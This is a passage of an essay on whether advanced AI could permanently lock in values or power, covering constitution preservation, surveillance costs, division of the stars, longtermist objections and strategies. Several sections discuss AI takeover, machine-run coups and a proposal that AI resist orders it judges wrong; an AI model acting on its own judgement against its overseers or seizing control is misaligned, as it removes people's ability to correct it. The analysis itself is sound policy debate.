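Storing the text exactly is the easy part. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a given line of the constitution becomes corrupted in any one copy. With a single copy, the chance of damage within a century is 63 per cent. Now suppose the government keeps five copies, and once a year a machine compares them, accepts the majority version and repairs the others. The line is lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year:

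10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The 10 is the number of ways three of the five copies can fail, and the 5 is the number of ways four can fail. The chance of losing the line is therefore about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1 per cent over a century. With eleven copies, the yearly chance would be below 1 in 2 billion.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that something corrupts all the copies at once, such as a bad software update, the chance of losing the line within a century rises to about 10 per cent, and adding more copies does not reduce it.

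Finnveden and colleagues accept that it is fair to assume the copies fail independently only for small hardware faults. They reply that larger accidents are rare and easy to notice, and that if the copies are spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. This is a good answer for fires and earthquakes but a weaker one for mistakes in reasoning, because an argument that convinces one copy that the constitution allows something its writers would have hated will probably convince identical copies too.

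### What stored values mean

Even a perfectly preserved constitution needs interpreting. Suppose it gives every person one vote, and someone makes a million copies of a digital mind. Judges would have to decide whether each copy is a person, a question the writers may never have considered.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds as well as words. For a hard case, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. If the copies kept disagreeing, it could choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its machines away from the argument that caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy and stop technological progress so that no new kinds of cases arose.

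That would preserve the values but require great sacrifices. It would also endanger any country with rivals, because they would keep improving their weapons. An institution can therefore safely refuse to learn only if it is already dominant.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing information and suppressing rebellion than about preventing AI from drifting from its goals. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years, leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens. They argue that such stability is feasible but say little about whether anybody would choose it.

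All of this, like a coup carried out by machines, requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend. But making such AI would be easier for a government trying to preserve its constitution than it is for AI companies, because human-level AI would be enough and a government without rivals could use slow and expensive ways of checking it. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve even this easier problem, the more likely result is rule by AI with the wrong goals, which could be just as permanent.

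### Rulers who never die

Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate a society. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks this regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

A regime run by copies of Stalin might not have survived their rivalry. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of the same person can come into conflict. Every Stalin might want to be in charge, and each would know how ruthless the others were. An AI designed to care about the regime and not about itself would be a much safer way to preserve it.

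In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects more broadly that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. He adds that software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough for stability. But firms change largely because their staff do, and nobody can restore a firm to its original state, as they can with software. Old software usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, and a ruler who controlled those surroundings could prevent that.

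Rulers could make their regime outlast them if they could choose the values of whoever comes next. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI, and the designers of those minds will choose their values. A dictator could populate a country with minds that sincerely approve of the regime, and would then not need secret police to keep them loyal.

Designed successors could also end moral progress even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. The same may be true of morality. If Europeans in 1700 could have designed their descendants' consciences, they might have made acceptance of slavery permanent while believing they were protecting decency.

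People might also redesign themselves. A believer could choose unshakeable faith and a wish never to lose it. MacAskill counts this as another source of stability, but it could easily have the opposite effect, because minds that can rewrite themselves could change faster than any human generation, and in many directions at once. While groups still compete, those that can adapt should usually outdo those with fixed beliefs. Without competition, minds with fixed beliefs would remain, while the others would keep changing, and sooner or later some of them would also choose a belief they could never give up. Self-modification therefore makes lock-in more likely mainly where competition has already ended.

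### Ending the rivalry

Rivalry could end if a single power came to dominate the world. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely in the decades after AGI, because a small lead could soon become decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a global government with no competitors could use AI to keep its constitution for an extremely long time.

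Such a government could afford to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, having a machine watch one person day and night would have cost $87,600 a year. The price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of these rates, watching one person would cost about $2,400 a year after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

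World domination wouldn't immediately settle the long-run future, because a dictator might later give up power or think hard about what to do with it. MacAskill thinks this is unlikely, partly because dictators don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

Stability could also protect good things. A world government might lock in human rights, or make the right to vote permanent while letting voters change everything else. But Hanson warns that any power strong enough to protect the long period of reflection that MacAskill favours could also make its own values permanent.

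Rivalry could also end without a winner if defence became permanently easier than attack. The advantage could last once a civilisation had invented nearly everything worth inventing, because there would be no new weapons left to overturn it. Whoever held a territory at that point could keep it, so the final division of territory would depend heavily on who held what by then.

### Dividing up the stars

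MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies within reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If AGI leads to very rapid industrial growth, the question of who owns the stars could arise surprisingly soon.

If settlers could defend a star system against anyone, the first division of the stars might last. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power at the time of the first launches would get most of the stars, and in an auction the richest bidders would. Even a carefully designed allocation might rest on a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards.

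Whether settlers could hold on to a star system is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains why invasion is difficult. Invaders can't rely on the defenders to help them slow down, so their ship has to carry its own braking fuel, which must be accelerated along with the ship. If the ship approaches at three times its exhaust speed, about 20 tonnes must leave home for every tonne that arrives, ignoring relativity.

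The first settlers have to brake just as later invaders do, so fuel alone doesn't favour the defender. The defender's advantage is that it may have had centuries to prepare, with a whole star's energy to use. A missile never needs to slow down, so destroying a distant system could be much easier than capturing it. The threat of destruction might be enough to make the system's owners give something up.

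Aliens could eventually upset any of these arrangements. Hanson expects humanity to face competition from them in roughly a billion years. That would be a good reason not to call a lock-in eternal, but it wouldn't help the people living under one before then.

### A third of the uncertainty in one century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall, or more than a sixth of the original variance, to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as concentrated power, enforced constitutions and space settlement. The estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and he says he isn't confident that these events will happen.

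An average fall of a third in uncertainty could describe two very different centuries. In one, the outcome certainly narrows, but only partly, as with the first draw from the self-reinforcing urn. In the other, there is a one in three chance that everything becomes fixed and a two in three chance that nothing does. People who expect the first would care most about slightly improving the odds of a good outcome, while those who expect the second would care most about avoiding one terrible event. In both, about two thirds of the uncertainty remains on average in 2100, so MacAskill's figure doesn't support the idea that the whole future will be decided in our lifetimes.

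The future could stop being open before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

Bootstrapping of this kind works only if each period in power makes the next one safer. Suppose the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. After ten stages, or about 10,000 years, the chance that they are still in power is 35 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk of losing power instead halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance that they rule forever is about 81 per cent. The risk in the first ten years is the same in both cases, so surviving that long wouldn't show which kind of government it is.

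Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to expect the risk to fall. Leaders can spread the cost of stability over time, improve their technology as they go, and decide later what to preserve. They may also start seeking stability for ordinary reasons. If AGI makes wars and political upheavals happen many times faster, even a ruler who only wants to survive to old age might need an unusually stable society.

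A more general argument is that a society has many chances to leave an open state but few to leave a locked one. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that some group locks in its rule, the chance that this has happened is 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. To stay open forever, a society would have to keep reducing that yearly chance, which would itself be a kind of lock-in, though a much more welcome one.

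### Do the effects wash out?

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weak points of his argument. He thought lock-in was a real possibility but that he hadn't made a thorough case for it. Finnveden and colleagues published their detailed case the following year.

Longtermism is the view that our best choices are often those that are best for the distant future. Its critics doubt that today's actions have lasting effects we can predict. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad separates two objections that people often treat as one.

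The first is that most effects fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists compared the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam and found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption half a century after the American bombing. There may be exceptions. Researchers have linked the plough to a lasting division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade to lower trust today, but Thorstad notes that such findings are rare and often disputed.

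On this evidence, history looks more like the self-correcting urn. But the bombed cities recovered in a world where people died, new generations replaced them and countries competed, and AGI might remove these causes of change. The findings are good evidence about ordinary events, such as a new factory or a lost election, but much weaker evidence about a constitution enforced by machines.

Thorstad himself accepts that preventing extinction has lasting effects. His example is the American programme that has mapped about 95 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. MacAskill argues that extinction differs less from other lasting changes than it seems to, because another civilisation might replace ours. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve on Earth, and even if none did, aliens might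 eventually settle this part of the universe. AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation. So anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be permanently bad already believes that events this century can change what kind of civilisation exists, as well as whether one exists.

Thorstad's other objection, which he calls washing out, is that lasting effects may be as likely to be bad as good. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into the founder's chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still hard to say whether it was for the better.

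Lock-in doesn't answer this objection, because a permanent effect can still be unpredictable. Thorstad's best example is OpenAI. People worried about AI safety gave it at least $30 million, hoping to make the industry more careful, and they may have helped create a company that builds dangerous systems. The money may have had a huge effect on the future, but the donors couldn't know whether that effect would be good or bad.

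Even so, a small difference in the odds can matter when the stakes are permanent. If a choice had a 52 per cent chance of a permanent gain and a 48 per cent chance of an equally large loss, the expected gain would be only 4 per cent of the full amount, but if that amount were enormous, this could still outweigh any short-term benefit. The objection is therefore strongest where we have no reason to favour either direction, and weak when the choice is between, say, letting one family control every police robot and letting an elected parliament do so.

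*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* raises the more exotic possibility that, in an infinite universe, every action has endless consequences and the ratio of good effects to bad becomes the same whatever we do. This assumes that good and bad effects are randomly distributed, which they wouldn't be during a lock-in.

MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* disputes this picture and calls his idea of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. The idea does need evidence, because the self-reinforcing urn model assumes it rather than supporting it. The main evidence is that AGI could remove familiar causes of change. Finnveden and colleagues argue this fairly well for death, natural disasters and internal rebellion, but less well for rivalry between states and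 drift in the goals of AI, so those two are the most likely sources of change after AGI.

### Would technofeudalism be permanent?

Technofeudalism in the platform sense has no obvious way to become permanent. A company that collects rents through an app store depends on laws it doesn't write and on customers who could switch to products that don't exist yet. To protect its position for centuries, it would need something like the mechanisms above.

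Whether technofeudalism in the ownership sense lasted would depend largely on whether the usual ways of losing wealth and power still worked.

| What could end the order | The order fades if | The order lasts if |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Heirs squander or divide fortunes | Owners live on, or machine-run trusts bind their heirs |
| Politics | Voters can still tax wealth | AI enforces a constitution that forbids it |
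| Revolt | Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Machines that obey the owners replace them |
| Invention | New industries make new people rich | The owners control the machines that invent |
| Foreign rivals | Other countries can outgrow or defeat it | One power dominates, or defence beats attack |

The owners wouldn't need every condition in the right-hand column at the start. A small group that used AI to seize power might begin with loyal machine soldiers, then use them to block taxes, and later try to extend their own lives. Each step would make the next easier, as in MacAskill's example of the world government. But an order that depended on human police, mortal owners and tolerant neighbours could collapse as past aristocracies have.

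The same tools could also make sharing permanent. A constitution enforced by AI could guarantee every citizen an equal stake in the machines as easily as it could forbid taxing the machines, so much depends on who writes the rules when AI becomes able to enforce them.

For this reason, even a brief technofeudal order could have lasting effects. If owners dominated the economy for only twenty years, their wealth on Earth might later shrink through taxes, inheritance and bad investments. But if governments auctioned the stars during that time and buyers could defend what they bought, the owners' descendants might still hold most of the galaxy long afterward.

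## How should the answer change what people do now?

A short-lived order that divided up the galaxy would be worth a great deal of effort to prevent, but only if effort could prevent it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, offer a way to keep these two points apart. They break the value of bringing something about into three factors:

- Significance is the average value it adds per year while it lasts.
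- Persistence is how long it lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time that would have been missing if the person had not acted.

Multiplying the three gives the value of the act. Suppose a government sets up a fund that pays every citizen a dividend. The fund does 5 units of good a year for 200 years, or 1,000 units in all. If the next government would have set up the same fund ten years later, the first government added only ten of those 200 years. The contingency is therefore 5 per cent, and the first government did 50 units of good.

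Determinists in effect set contingency near zero, though they can still think, as Barnett and colleagues do, that full automation is important and lasting. If the fund in the example lasted two million years, its contingency would fall to 0.0005 per cent, but the first government's contribution would still be worth 50 units because it only changes a date. Permanence multiplies the value of an act only when the outcome itself is open, so people who think some of the future may become fixed this century have good reason to care which parts of it are open.

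Each feature of the future needs its own estimate. The contingency of full automation might be close to zero, while the contingency of who owns the machines might be large. The framework doesn't supply these estimates, and MacAskill and colleagues say other frameworks will suit some decisions better.

People have been bad at judging whether outcomes are inevitable. According to Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade believed it could not be changed. A small group of London activists began campaigning in the late 1780s, and within a few years the movement had spread faster than anyone could have predicted. Rob Wiblin remarks on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the end of slavery now feels as inevitable as the slave trade once did. The feeling that an outcome is inevitable is therefore poor evidence of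 whether it is.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

People usually argue that a particular act makes no long-run difference by saying that someone else would do it anyway. This holds when a capable substitute is ready, would act soon and would do much the same thing, so that the actor changes only the date and style of the result. Richard Seed's claim about human cloning failed because no capable substitute appeared. Several AI companies are within months of each other, so the argument is much stronger when applied to whether one company's withdrawal would prevent AGI.

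The argument that one person's choices make little difference is weaker for questions of speed. If one of a hundred researchers setting the pace at a leading company leaves, and the replacement is half as good, progress slows by half a per cent, or about five and a half days over three years. That delay hardly matters to the history of technology, but across eight billion people it adds up to about 120 million years of life lived before AGI instead of after it. Whether the delay is good or bad depends on what AGI does.

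A researcher who leaves may also be hard to replace. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay against the view that superintelligence is bound to come, points out that the people who can push the frontier forward are so few that they keep moving between the same companies. Its count of two frontier companies is too low now that Google is releasing frontier models again. But if the pool is small, the replacement probably comes from another AI project, which then has to find a replacement too.

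The argument can also hold for each company but not for all of them together. If ten companies could build AGI, each can correctly say that the other nine would continue if it stopped, but if all ten stopped, nobody would build AGI. A company that stops publicly, or is the first to accept an inspection rule, can make it easier for the next company to do the same. A calculation that treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed leaves out this effect.

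Some people who work on AI argue both that somebody will build AGI anyway and that it's better if a careful person does. These arguments are consistent if AGI is certain to be built but its form is still undecided. But then the case for taking the job depends entirely on the second argument, so the careful person needs some evidence that they would make different decisions from whoever would otherwise have the job.

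The physicist Michael Nielsen describes a harder case in *Which Future?* (2026). Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project after it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing an atomic bomb. He knew that leaving wouldn't change whether the Allies built or used one. But in the 1950s he showed that an American hydrogen bomb test had harmed Marshall Islanders, harm the United States had at first denied. He also co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped make later nuclear treaties possible. Someone who counted only the work Rotblat withheld from the bomb would have judged his resignation pointless. His example shows what a replacement calculation can miss, but most people who resign don't go on to do anything like this.

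John Wheeler, another physicist on the project, cared about the timing of the bomb as much as the outcome. He regretted that the project hadn't produced it sooner, because his brother was killed in Italy in 1944.

### Betting that the future is open

Someone who thinks the future is probably fixed may still have good reason to try to change it. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that the outcome is fixed, and that an action would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point if it isn't. Overall, the action raises the chance by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points. If you were 95 per cent sure, it would still raise the chance by 0.05 points. The gain is zero only if you are certain. If the future turns out to be fixed, you have lost only the time, money and effort you put in.

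Whether the act is worthwhile also depends on what else you could do with the same effort. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1,000 units, so the act is worth 2 units if you are 80 per cent sure that the future is fixed. Suppose also that the same effort, spent on helping people who lose their jobs, would do 1.5 units of good whether the future is fixed or not. Trying to change the outcome is then better if you are 80 per cent sure, equally good at 85 per cent, and worse above that.

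Acts can also backfire. If an act has a 60 per cent chance of raising the odds of a good outcome by one point and a 40 per cent chance of lowering them by one point, it raises them by only 0.2 points on average if the future is still open. Doubt about the direction cuts the act's value to a fifth, the same reduction as an 80 per cent belief in determinism. With both doubts, the average gain is 0.04 points, worth 0.4 units, so helping the displaced workers is much better.

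Efforts to influence the future of AI can backfire, as the early donations to OpenAI may show. In 2021, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, still gave the company as an example of an organisation working to align advanced AI with the right values. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Their effect is hard to measure, but investors and customers surely did more.

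Greaves and colleagues also give numbers that make the bet look overwhelmingly good. They assume humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years with ten billion people living in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 per cent, every £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best charities that help people now save about four lives with the same money.

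If the grants worked only in open worlds, an 80 per cent belief in determinism would cut their expected benefit from 10,000 lives to 2,000. You would have to be more than 99.96 per cent sure that the future is fixed before ordinary charities did better. But nobody knows whether £1 billion would cut the risk by that much, or whether it would raise it. Anyone who thinks the grants are as likely to raise the risk as to lower it should expect no benefit from them, however many people the future might hold. The case for the grants is strongest when there is a considerable chance that the future is open and it is fairly clear that they would lower the risk, because then the case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number.

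Action can also do a lot of good even if the long-run outcome is already determined. Delaying a bad outcome gives billions of people more years of a better life, and so does hastening a good one, which Barnett and colleagues believe is coming. Either way, people who lose their jobs need an income in the meantime.

### Beliefs that cause races

In the bet, what people believe about the future doesn't affect it, which is a reasonable assumption for most people but not for governments and AI companies. Fisher and Severini trace the problem to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to be first to a superintelligent machine because the advantage would be so great. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

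The earlier example of two countries racing to build superintelligence shows how this could happen. Racing alone was worth −45 to a country, holding back while the rival raced −75, both racing −60 and both holding back 0. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Holding back is then worth −75*p* and racing is worth −45 − 15*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is below 75 per cent. If both governments put the chance at 70 per cent, both will hold back, having overestimated the chance that the other would race. If both put it at 80 per cent, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as evidence that its estimate was right.

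The threshold depends on how bad it would be to lose control of the machines. If it were twice as bad, holding back would be better up to about 86 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a moratorium also serves a country's own interests if losing control would be bad enough, and argues that governments are moving that way. Its evidence includes expert warnings, a survey in which about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause, and an agreement, reached by May 2024, between eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. The agreement is weak evidence, because setting up an institute is a very small sacrifice for a government compared with giving up AGI.

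Some people also benefit from portraying rivals as determined to race. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), companies that want less regulation amplify fears of foreign competition, and the behaviour those fears excuse then makes the other side feel less safe. Belief in inevitability is also convenient for lawmakers. At the US Senate hearings, Senator Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet did not consider slowing it down. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* notes that assuming inevitability makes a legislator's job easier in many ways, because it takes the most difficult options off the agenda.

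But belief is only part of the cause. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 that expecting AGI soon was closer to faith than to science. AI has improved so much since then that considerable evidence now supports the expectation, and companies would be racing for revenue even if nobody used the word "inevitable". Governments' beliefs about each other are easier to change, because inspections and open talks can provide evidence of what the other side is doing.

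### Overrating your own influence

People can also make the opposite mistake of overestimating how much individual reformers matter. MacAskill's history of the abolition of slavery singles out Benjamin Lay, a campaigner who changed people's moral views. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that this history leaves out Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian revolution, and Abraham Lincoln, and that it underrates the revolts, wars and payments to slave owners that helped to end slavery. Reformers may find the account with Lay more flattering, but abolition could have been highly contingent without depending much on any one reformer.

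The same temptation exists at AI companies. If five developers each race because they think they are the most responsible, at least four of them are wrong. MacAskill's model, which treats the future's value as the product of several independent factors, even gives some support to putting one person in charge. A single decision-maker who got every factor right would produce a better future than many who each got something wrong, so the gamble could have a higher expected value even if that person did slightly worse on each factor on average.

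MacAskill raises this argument in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and then gives reasons to distrust it. People who gain power often don't use it as they intended, and they may be wrong about who is responsible. Plans that others want are also more likely to succeed than plans that take something away from them. He doesn't think these reasons rule out seeking influence, since the movements for abolition and women's suffrage spent decades building theirs. But they do favour giving power to other people and winning arguments in public, rather than gathering power for oneself.

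### Five strategies

People's views about determinism lead them to different strategies. Accelerating AI development, which Mechanize recommends, makes sense if the long-run outcome is fixed and good, and getting there quickly does little harm. The case for it is much weaker if any of these conditions is false.

Adapting means preparing for automation without trying to redirect it, for example by giving citizens a share of the income it produces. This does some good in nearly every future, but if anything about the future is still undecided, it leaves the decision to people who are more confident that they can influence it.

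Steering is the third strategy, and differential technological development is its main form. Nielsen accepts that much of the early tech tree may have been inevitable, but he thinks the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them. Their choices about what to explore therefore matter more as technology advances. He wants people to increase the "supply of safety", and argues that public and charitable money does most good where markets provide too little of it. Markets provide safety well when customers quickly see who caused the harm. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when the harm is slow or falls on everyone, as with asbestos and air pollution.

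By this test, much of the work on making AI systems obedient needs little outside help, because companies already want products that do what customers ask. Nielsen thinks such work even speeds up the race. He compares it to trying to make matches safe, when building materials, alarms and fire codes are what protect a city from fire. The United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014.

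The comparison understates the value of the AI companies' work in one respect, because AI systems, unlike matches, might seek power themselves. If so, making them trustworthy is a large part of making the world safe, and customers may not notice a well-hidden failure until it is too late. Nielsen counts this as part of the problem. His broader point also complicates differential development, because the knowledge that lets biologists design a better treatment can also help someone design a worse disease. Finding protective uses for such knowledge, such as cleaner air in buildings, is easier than finding knowledge that can only be used for protection.

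Slowing down alone is hard, but there are ways to make it easier. MacAskill suggests limits that rivals can check from outside, such as a cap on how many power stations or chips each country builds each year. He argues that leaders have an interest in agreeing, because an economy that doubled every six months could remove them from power. A country in the lead could also offer to share the benefits, since a guaranteed 80 per cent of very large gains is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of them. The caps are easier to apply to factories and energy than to software, and he admits that software improvements alone might make AI advance extremely fast.

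*On Inevitability* argues that the only solution is never to build superintelligence, because no law or institution will protect humans once they are economically useless. Oddly, the essay treats ruin as certain if superintelligence is built, while denying that building it is inevitable. The record of oil states suggests that institutions could still make a great deal of difference.

The last strategy is to preserve options. MacAskill develops it most fully in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stopping place from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who should climb to high ground before choosing a direction. Some things would help a society whatever it wanted, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and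 a low risk of catastrophe. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination now, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. In an interview with Wiblin the next month, he warned again that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

Waiting is valuable only if people learn something and nobody else decides in the meantime. Suppose society must choose between two permanent arrangements and has a 50 per cent chance of picking the better one today. If ten years of reflection would raise that to 80 per cent, waiting is worth it as long as the chance that somebody takes over the decision and picks the worse one is below 37.5 per cent.

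Viatopia also doesn't settle whether to accelerate AI or slow it down, a question MacAskill says a piecemeal approach can't answer. His list includes both great wealth and a low risk of catastrophe, and a society that wants both as soon as possible still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Charbel Raphael, replying on an online forum, argues that a common goal may be hard to create on purpose because shared values usually emerge from history, not design. But he thinks it has been done before, with the United Nations Charter, and proposes that any organisation building superintelligence commit to preserving options, distributing power and keeping decisions reversible.

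### Surviving or doing better

People who want to influence the long-run future also have to choose between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which humanity survives. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes his illustrative example, in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future achieves, on average, 10 per cent of the possible value. In that example, raising the average to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would do as much good as raising the average from 10 to 10.125 per cent.

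Nobody can measure whether they have met the second target, even though it looks tiny. An engineer can calculate how much an asteroid defence reduces the risk of an impact, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a space treaty has made the next million years slightly better. MacAskill calls this difficulty the strongest argument against his view.

Moral views affect the choice too. Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction may not be so bad if what matters is making people's lives good rather than creating more people, or if bad lives count for more than good ones. But they argue that these views still give reasons to improve the future, because AI may have lasting effects on whoever exists.

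MacAskill's essay for Forethought lists possible actions, many of which he expects to prove misguided or even harmful. Some would keep decisions open. New laws could expire unless legislators renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought even whole constitutions should lapse after 19 years. Governments similarly set up Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They began negotiating permanent agreements five years later. MacAskill would also add a clause to space laws making any claim to resources beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

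Other actions would steer AI's long-run future. Countries could change how they vote, since researchers have long known of better methods than letting each voter name one candidate. AI advisers could help voters and politicians avoid mistakes. Developers could give AI good values of its own, so that it would resist a selfish ruler and treat people decently if it ever took control.

That last proposal conflicts with preventing an AI takeover, as MacAskill acknowledges. An AI that refuses orders it considers wrong is useful if a tyrant gives the orders, but dangerous if the AI is mistaken. Rights for digital minds raise a similar problem, since granting too many too soon could help AI take over. Conversely, having a single project build superintelligence might make an accident less likely but a dictatorship more likely.

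### What to do without knowing

People who can't tell which future is coming can look for actions that would do some good in most possible futures and little harm in the others.

| Action | If full automation is coming anyway | If more than that is open | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving every citizen shares in AI companies | Replaces some lost wages | Gives voters a stake to defend | A government could seize the fund |
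| Vaccines, clean air and software repair | Fewer deaths on the way | Makes it safer for many people to have AI | Some of the knowledge helps attackers |
| Several suppliers for military AI, which must obey the law | Makes a coup harder | Keeps elections meaningful | More companies for spies to steal from |
| Major AI laws that expire | Allows repairs as conditions change | Keeps early mistakes from becoming permanent | Good protections could lapse too |
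| Better ways to verify limits on AI | Makes safety rules enforceable | Makes a treaty possible | Inspectors could become too powerful |

Nielsen's work is relevant to the last risk. Whoever watches others gains power over them, so he wants monitoring designed to protect people without requiring them to trust the authorities. Cryptographers are already working on methods for this, some of which could let an inspector confirm a fact about a nuclear warhead without learning how it was made.

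Pushing one's own country or company to win the AI race is a much worse option. It helps only if the winner keeps control, uses it well and hasn't provoked others into racing harder. Speeding up AI by a year is also hard to justify for someone who doesn't know whether the outcome will be good.

When to take these actions depends on who still has influence. MacAskill points out that AI researchers can affect the industry by choosing where to work, but will lose most of that influence once AI automates their research. Greaves and colleagues suggested in 2021 that donors could put money into a fund and wait for a good opportunity to shape the long-term future. One example they gave was the period before advanced AI is widely deployed, so those donors now have a reason to spend.
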